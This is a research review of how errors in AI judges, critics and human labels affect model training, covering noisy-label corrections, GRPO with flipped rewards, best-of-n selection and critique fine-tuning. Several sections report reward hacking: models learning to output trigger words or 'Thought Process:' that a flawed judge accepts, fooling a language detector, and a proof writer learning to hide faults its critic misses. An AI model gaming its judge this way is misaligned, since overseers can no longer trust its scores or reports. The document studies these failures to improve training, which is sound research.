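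The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every critic. This is doubtful because the AI judge in the peer-review benchmark was far more lenient toward GPT-5.2 than toward Gemini. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines PPI++, an alternative that avoids this assumption by using human labels for each critic separately. PPI++ takes the share of claims that people accepted in a small sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on that sample.

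Neither method removes the experts' own errors. A judge calibrated against a scientist who accepts 86.5% of claims will produce an estimate of 86.5%, even if 92% of the claims are true.

### Random and patterned errors in training data

A model trained on labelled examples can average out some of the mistakes in them. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested when this works. They doubted that any single kappa threshold could show that labels were good enough, although computational linguists at the time widely treated 0.8 as proof.

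They simulated data in which the correct labels were known. Each of 3,000 items had one feature with five possible values and one of five labels. They corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder, trained a small neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, covering kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of relationship between the feature and the label.

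When the coder's mistakes were random, the network did not learn them, even at very low kappas. It scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was sometimes right where the coder had been wrong. When the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its test score then overstated its true performance, because the test labels contained the same bias. With a very strong relationship between feature and label, this overstatement happened below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it happened at kappas that researchers considered tolerable, and with a weak one it could happen above 0.8.

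The simulation's exact thresholds do not transfer to critiques, but the mechanism does. Every scientist was told to reject a claim on any slight doubt, and this shared instruction may have caused patterned errors in their labels. A critic trained on those labels could learn to avoid criticisms that are true but hard to confirm, and it would score better for doing so on a test that used more of the scientists' labels.

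Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreement by testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's on the items where they disagree. This cannot work for correct-or-incorrect labels, because the two labels on every disputed item are opposites, so one always predicts the other. For critiques, it is better to check whether disagreements cluster by subject, critic or claim length, although this will still miss any errors that both raters make.

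Work on learning from noisy labels usually treats error as random rather than patterned, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. The probability that a rater accepts a claim is then FPR + J × (the probability that it is true). If J is positive, claims that are more likely to be true are also more likely to be accepted, so a model that learns to predict the labels ranks claims in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study from gamma-ray astronomy, makes this point and adds that the only remaining difficulty is setting the threshold between the two classes.

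Training can also correct for the errors directly if their rates are known. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) describes an approach by Natarajan and colleagues that changes the loss, the penalty a model receives for a wrong prediction, so that its average over noisy labels equals what it would have been with clean ones. With equal error rates, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × loss for the given label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

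When e is 6.6%, the given label gets a weight of 1.08 and the opposite label gets −0.08. When e is 15%, the weights are about 1.21 and −0.21. As e approaches one half, the denominator, which is again J, approaches zero and the corrected loss becomes too erratic to use.

All of this fails if errors depend on the content of the item, a limitation that *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) acknowledges. Suppose raters accept 95% of true claims about both a paper's text and its code. They accept only 5% of false claims about the text, but 60% of false claims about the code, which they rarely read. If 80% of the claims about text and 60% of the claims about code are true, the raters will accept 77% of the claims about text and 81% of those about code. A critic trained on these labels would learn that criticising code is safer, even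 though its claims about code are twice as likely to be false.

### J in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the labels that matter are the rewards for a model's outputs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a checker gives some of these rewards by mistake. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. In the simplest version of their model, the share of wrong answers, b, changes at the rate

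−η × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers die out. If it accepts both equally often the model drifts, and if J is negative the model gets worse.

On this account, random errors slow training but don't change its end result. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The delay grows late in training. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time, but if the checker rejects some right answers, the share falls only in inverse proportion to training time.

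One experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 programming problems while flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
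| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results confirm that the direction changes around zero. They don't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with large gaps remaining, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the end point. Their experiments also left out the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. Their theory predicts that with this penalty, training settles at a level of accuracy that depends on J, so random errors would cause a permanent loss.

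The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong programs does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their late-training rates, but the faster rate belongs to a checker that never rejects right answers, so those rates predict the reverse. σ is a more likely explanation. When only 13% of answers are right, a checker that rejects 70% of the right answers and accepts no wrong ones gives few rewards. This makes σ small, and the formula predicts that the model will learn more than twice as fast as with the other checker. When 87% of answers are right, the formula predicts the opposite. If errors are random, the kind that does more harm therefore depends on how good the model already is.

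Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, and some of their figures can be converted into J. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. These figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), which uses a small language model to re-examine answers that the rules rejected, estimates from the result how often the rules are wrong, and adjusts training accordingly. In another surveyed study, a similar correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates.

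J also doesn't predict how much random error a particular model will tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the more reassuring results may not be typical.

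When critiques supply the reward, the relevant J is that of the resulting score for the output, which can differ from the J of raters judging the critique's claims. A critic can make mostly true claims and still score bad work highly if it overlooks the worst faults.

### How training finds a judge's systematic errors

A model can learn to produce the feature of the output that a systematic error is tied to, but it has nothing to learn from random errors because the answers that benefit from them have nothing in common.

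Suppose a judge accepts any proof that contains a certain confident phrase and judges all other proofs correctly. A model attempts a difficult theorem eight times and fails each time, but one attempt happens to include the phrase. The judge gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average (0.125) and divides by the standard deviation (0.33), so the attempt with the phrase gets a score of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. The same thing happens on other theorems the model cannot prove. Each proof requires different mathematics, but the same phrase works for every theorem, so the phrase is much easier to learn.

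Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers with a checker that had a planted weakness. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word but kept most of its ability to do the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off below normal. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write a program and invent its output, and it got almost none of the sums right. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker, 0.6% with the "python" checker and 85.6% with a sound checker.

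These outcomes depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The initial error rate did not predict them. Triggers that went with bad answers caused a collapse if they were frequent, but usually faded away if they were rare. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or too low, and training levelled off early. When the researchers changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse, probably because it now pushed the model consistently in one direction.

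Wrongful rejections did much less damage. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Of the two models trained with it, one learned to answer in Chinese and the other found a way to fool the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic after a delay. This suggests that a critic that regularly objects to a harmless habit will mostly distort style, while one that regularly overlooks a type of fault can stop a model from improving. The exception is a false objection to everything in some area of work, because the model then gets no useful signal there.

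A judge's agreement with experts overstates how safe it is to train a model against that judge, because researchers usually measure agreement on outputs from before training. A weakness that affects 1% of those outputs lowers agreement by at most one percentage point, but training can make nearly all of the model's outputs exploit it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. They recommend measuring a judge's error rates on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

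Models don't exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which incomplete software tests raised a model's rewards over 800 steps without lowering its accuracy on new problems, apparently because the model had no general way to trigger the errors. Developers can rarely know in advance whether a judge's errors are the kind a model will exploit. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth step largely restored learning where accuracy had levelled off, but they had to replace it on every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct answers.

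### Choosing the best of many outputs

A judge's errors can be exploited without any training. A common way to improve results is to generate many answers and keep one that the judge accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that with a perfect checker, one could keep generating answers until a right one appeared, but unit tests and AI judges also accept wrong answers.

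The limit follows from the judge's error rates. If a share a of the answers to a question are right, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

The chance that an accepted answer is right does not depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 70% of the time. Ten attempts make it 96% likely that the judge accepts at least one answer, but each accepted answer still has a 70% chance of being right. On a harder question that the model gets right 2% of the time, that chance drops to 16%.

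J is a poor guide to how well a judge selects answers. The judge in the example has a J of 0.85. Another judge that accepts half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones has a J of only 0.49, yet 93% of the answers it accepts are right. Its wrongful rejections only mean that more attempts are needed. In training, they would slow learning considerably, so a judge that is better at selecting answers may be a worse source of rewards.

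Adding judges doesn't necessarily raise the limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that when AI judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of nine accepts it 73% of the time. Wrong answers from stronger models also passed fixed checks more often, so a judge's error rates need to be measured again whenever the model writing the answers changes.

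## Training experiments with imperfect critiques

In theory, random errors in critiques mostly slow training, while systematic errors can stall or reverse it. Testing this in real training runs requires knowing how many of the critiques were wrong. Researchers estimated that share in a few experiments, and in others they set an error rate by corrupting the rewards.

### Imitating flawed critiques

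Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained small models on critiques by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and the unreliable answers that came with them from the WebInstruct data set. GPT-4o critiqued each answer, and the small models learned to write the same critiques. In the tests, though, the models only had to solve problems.

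The researchers inspected 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in roughly 20%. Some critiques marked a correct step as wrong, some missed an error, and some explained an error imprecisely. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. GPT-4o also seems to have been lenient, since it judged about 56% of the answers correct, while Wang and colleagues reported that over 50% of the answers in the same material were wrong. If both figures are right, GPT-4o accepted wrong answers in at least 6% of cases.

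The main comparison was with training on answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three open models from 2024.

| Training material | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Original answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
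| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

The critiques were the best training material for all three models, despite their errors. Training on the original answers made every model worse, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half its accuracy. More than half of the answers were wrong, compared with only about a fifth of the critiques, so these results don't show that a wrong critique is less harmful than a wrong answer. A critique with one mistaken remark may also contain a lot of correct mathematics.

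Filtering the answers helped, as the third row shows. Wang and colleagues left filtering the critiques to future work, so their experiment does not show how much better the models would have become with sound critiques.

The experiment that came closest to testing the effect of wrong critiques replaced GPT-4o with a weaker critic, GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 52.0% across six tests instead of 57.1%, which suggests that better critiques train better models. But the 20% error estimate covers only GPT-4o's critiques, and a weaker critic may also write less detailed ones, so we cannot attribute the five-point drop to wrong claims. The 52.0% average is still slightly above the 50.4% from training on GPT-4o's own answers, but that lead comes entirely from Minerva-Math. Without that test, the two averages are almost equal.

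In the same project, critiques were much less useful for revision. When the researchers had a model criticise and refine its own answers, it consistently did worse than when it answered directly, because it overlooked real errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong. A model revising an answer has to act on particular claims, which a model imitating 50,000 critiques does not, so a single false claim can ruin a correct solution.

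### Filtering critiques before training

A few months earlier, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove wrong claims from critiques before training in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. Their method, MultiCritique, had GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each criticise the same 32,100 answers. Each critique listed claims, with the location and severity of each fault. GPT-4 then sorted the claims into seven quality categories, discarded or corrected the ones it considered flawed, and merged the rest into one critique.

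A small model trained on the merged critiques wrote critiques that scored 5.17 out of 10, compared with 5.07 after training on GPT-4's critiques alone and between 4.84 and 5.01 after training on those of each of the other three models. The small gain over GPT-4's critiques may have come from removing wrong claims or from pooling the claims of four models, since the comparison changed both at once. GPT-4 also graded the results, with human-checked critiques as a reference, so any kind of false claim it failed to recognise could pass the filter and also go undetected in the grading.

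Lan and colleagues did test a filter separately in the next stage, reinforcement learning. They paired critiques of the same answer and trained a reward model to prefer the critique in which GPT-4 had found fewer or milder flaws. Because GPT-4 could misjudge the critiques, they had four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique, and kept a pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average. Another reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where they compared the revisions with the known answer.

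The table compares models trained with and without this filter. They learned from a fuller version of the training data, so their scores are not comparable with the 5.17 above.

| Training | Quality of written critiques (1 to 10) | Correlation between the critic's scores and human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.71 | 0.58 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on filtered pairs | 6.07 | 0.63 |
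| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on unfiltered pairs | 4.84 | 0.63 |

Without the filter, reinforcement learning made the written critiques worse than before. The critic's scores for answers improved by the same amount with or without the filter, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the harm. The filter also reduced the number of pairs, which could have affected the result, but fewer examples would normally be a disadvantage.

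### A reward for naming real faults

DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system from November 2025, addresses this gap between scores and reasons with two rewards. Shao and colleagues first had mathematicians score a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a critic to list the problems in each proof and give a score of its own, with the reward

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

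Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A critic that also gives 0.5 receives the full reward of 1, even if the only error it reports is an algebraic one that does not exist.

The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the critic's lists as well, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems existed and justified the score. They trained a second model to predict these ratings and continued training the critic with

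reward = format × score reward × quality rating

where the format term is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the second model recognises the algebraic error as invented and rates the critique 0, the critic now receives nothing. A critic that names the skipped case and gives 0.5 still receives 1. Multiplication ensures that a critic cannot make up for invented faults with an accurate score.

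With this change, the average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as mentioned earlier. If the second model, like the experts, rated each critique 0, 0.5 or 1, then between 15% and 30% of critiques fell short of full marks before the change, depending on whether those critiques received 0 or 0.5. Afterwards, between 4% and 8% did. The improved critic had also trained on the examples of rated critiques, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

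The critic in turn supplies rewards to the model that writes the proofs. That model must attach an assessment of its own proof, and its reward is

0.76 × critic's score for the proof + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment)

A writer that produces a worthless proof can earn a reward of 0.24 if it admits the proof is worthless, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. This incentive depends on the critic noticing the fault. If the critic mistakenly scores the proof 1, the writer can earn the full reward by claiming perfection, but only 0.76 by admitting the proof is worthless. When the critic misses a fault, it therefore also teaches the writer not to report that kind of fault.

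In the last two rounds of training, AI labels replaced the experts' entirely. The critic examined each proof many times, and the second model checked any problems it reported. If the second model confirmed enough of the harshest critiques, the proof received their score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a perfect score of 1. As with panels of AI judges, repetition helps only if the oversights are random. If the critic cannot recognise a fault, the faulty proof enters the next round labelled as perfect. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

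The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, with mathematicians grading its proofs. These results are good evidence that AI critiques can support training in mathematics. They are weaker evidence that the second reward helped, because the reported experiments don't include a proof writer trained without it. For the hardest problems, the system also used a very large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof.

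### Judges that seem accurate before training

Outside mathematics, AI judges often supply rewards by comparing an answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. This comparison resembles a critique divided into claims. Gupta and Joshi's survey of reward errors covers several studies from 2026 that measured how often such judges were wrong.

In one study of medical answers, a weak judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives compared with a panel of stronger models. If these are rates, its J (one minus the two error rates) was about 0.83, which in theory would make it a good source of rewards if its errors were random. But during training, the share of the model's newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. The model had evidently learned to produce the kinds of answers that the judge credited by mistake.

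A stronger judge showed no such trend, but other AI judges that compared answers without seeing the rubric still preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. Training with a rubric that leaves out the most important qualities can fail even when the judge scores each criterion correctly.

Another study tested this more directly by giving a judge eight known biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. A short trial run could therefore have ended before some of the problems appeared.

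More accurate judges generally, but not always, train better models. In one comparison in the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a judge that worked through a checklist trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test.

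How a developer uses the judge's output also matters. In one study, researchers trained a small model using only rewards from a model that rates each step of a mathematical solution. The small model learned to exploit the ratings, and its accuracy on school-level problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The researchers avoided this when they used the ratings only for problems on which every attempt had failed.

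### Rewards corrupted on purpose

Natural judges differ in many ways besides their error rates. To isolate the effect of errors, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers randomly flipped some of the test results during training, then used the true results to evaluate the models on 90 other problems.

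They inverted results in four patterns, each affecting 10% of results on average. The table gives each model's best score. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for badly formatted answers.

| Results inverted together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.487 | 0.609 |
| None (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
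| One test's results for every program | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results, independently | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected programs separately lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, while errors that affected every program for a problem did much less harm. Most of the corrupted settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

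The way GRPO compares answers probably explains much of this. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem and they all fail. Correct rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if an error inverts the results for the whole problem, because all eight programs then appear to pass. But if each program has an independent 10% chance of an error, there is a 57% chance that at least one will appear to pass. Training then strongly reinforces any program that appears to pass over the others, though all of them are faulty.

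At higher error rates, Plesner and colleagues tested mainly the mildest pattern, in which all results for a problem change together. Compared with training on correct rewards, Qwen3 8B's score changed by at most one point at error rates up to 20%, fell about two points at 30%, and fell substantially at 40%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Mistakes about individual critiques are more like errors that affect one program at a time, so label errors would probably do more harm than these results indicate.

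Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached 0.871, or 93% of the improvement from correct rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704, or about half of that improvement. Each figure comes from one run, and the two judges may have differed in the pattern of their errors as well as the number.

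These random errors also differ from human ones in how consistently they recur. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a program wrongly rejected in one round could pass in the next, whereas a rater who misunderstands a field's norms makes the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with persistent errors, in which the researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones from a model. Accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

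The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues compare random and systematic errors most directly, because they used the same task, models and training for both. With correct rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% delayed this rise but mostly led to similar final accuracy. The checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so improving earned the model little extra reward, and learning stopped early.

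Gupta and Joshi also report that the model did not learn to exploit the planted trigger word when the word worked only half the time. Alternating between judges with different weaknesses might therefore offer some protection, though not against a weakness they share.

Researchers have also corrupted the criteria themselves, which is closer to training on false critiques. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete rubrics lowered a model's performance gradually, but negated rubrics, which reward the opposite of what they should, reduced its score from 23.4 to 2.9. A critic that leaves out some faults probably does far less harm than one that consistently praises them.

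### Improvement under random rewards

A model that improves after training on imperfect rewards has not necessarily learned from them. In 2025, a team led by Rulin Shao trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so the gain from random rewards was nearly three quarters as large, even though they carried no information about which answers were right.

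The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, another Qwen model's performance barely changed when J was zero.

Random rewards are as likely to go to wrong answers as to right ones, so their effects should cancel out on average. One explanation for the improvement is clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. Clipping may reinforce behaviour that is already common in the model. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it in mathematics, so training on random rewards may improve its results by making it write code more often.

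Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Other researchers doubt that the effect of clipping is large enough to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model.

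Some of the apparent improvement may also come from formatting. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt wording, and that an experiment on random rewards had omitted the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. If a model starts with a low score because it formats answers badly, training can raise the score without improving its mathematics.

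The prompt can affect training even when it contains no problem to solve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random text. The results differed sharply depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on the same answers and the same random rewards.

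Given these findings, a critic's value is better measured by how much its rewards improve on random ones. Suppose a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from an AI critic, and the model's score on MATH-500 rises by 25 points. Random rewards raise the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raise it by 29.1, so only 7.7 points depend on the rewards being right. The critic supplied 3.6 of those 7.7 points, or 47%, even though its total gain is 86% of the gain from correct rewards.

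Training experiments are easier to interpret when they include a run with uninformative rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model reached 75.9% on a mathematics test when trained with correct rewards, and 72.0% when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. The model did not learn when 50% were flipped, which leaves no information in the rewards. Its success at 40% therefore depended on the information that remained.

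Critique Fine-Tuning is harder to assess. Training on critiques beat the best training on answers by 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but by only 3.5 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Some of the larger gains on the Qwen models may come from abilities that almost any mathematical text would bring out. A useful control would be to shuffle the critiques before training, so that each is paired with an answer it wasn't written for. If the model improved almost as much, the correctness of the critiques could not have mattered much.

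### Rater agreement as an untested variable

Fine-tuning on critiques still worked better than training on answers when about a fifth of the critiques contained errors. Reinforcement learning also worked with random errors at similar rates, though with some loss of accuracy. It failed when judges were consistently lenient in ways a model could exploit, even if the judges had seemed accurate beforehand. Both revision by self-critique and reinforcement learning on unfiltered pairs of critiques made results worse.

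None of these experiments varied only how well raters agreed. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini changed the whole text of the critiques. MultiCritique's filter changed the number of training pairs, and training CriticGPT without inserted bugs changed the code it learned from. Flipping rewards holds everything else constant, but the resulting errors lack the patterns of human mistakes.

The experiments with flipped rewards still allow a rough estimate of the loss from moderate agreement between raters. If raters' errors are random and half the claims are true, moderate agreement means that 11 to 18% of claims are labeled wrongly. In the programming experiment, a 10% error rate on individual results or programs took 3 to 5 points off a total improvement of 30 to 41. The loss from moderate agreement would probably be somewhat larger, and larger still if the raters made the same mistakes repeatedly.

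To test this directly, researchers could have several experts label the same critiques and then train three critics that differ only in their labels. The first would learn from one expert's labels, the second from the majority's labels, and the third from the majority's labels after some were flipped at random, as often as that expert disagreed with the majority. If the first critic did worse than the third, the cause would be the pattern of that expert's mistakes, since both critics would have the same number of labels that differ from the majority's.
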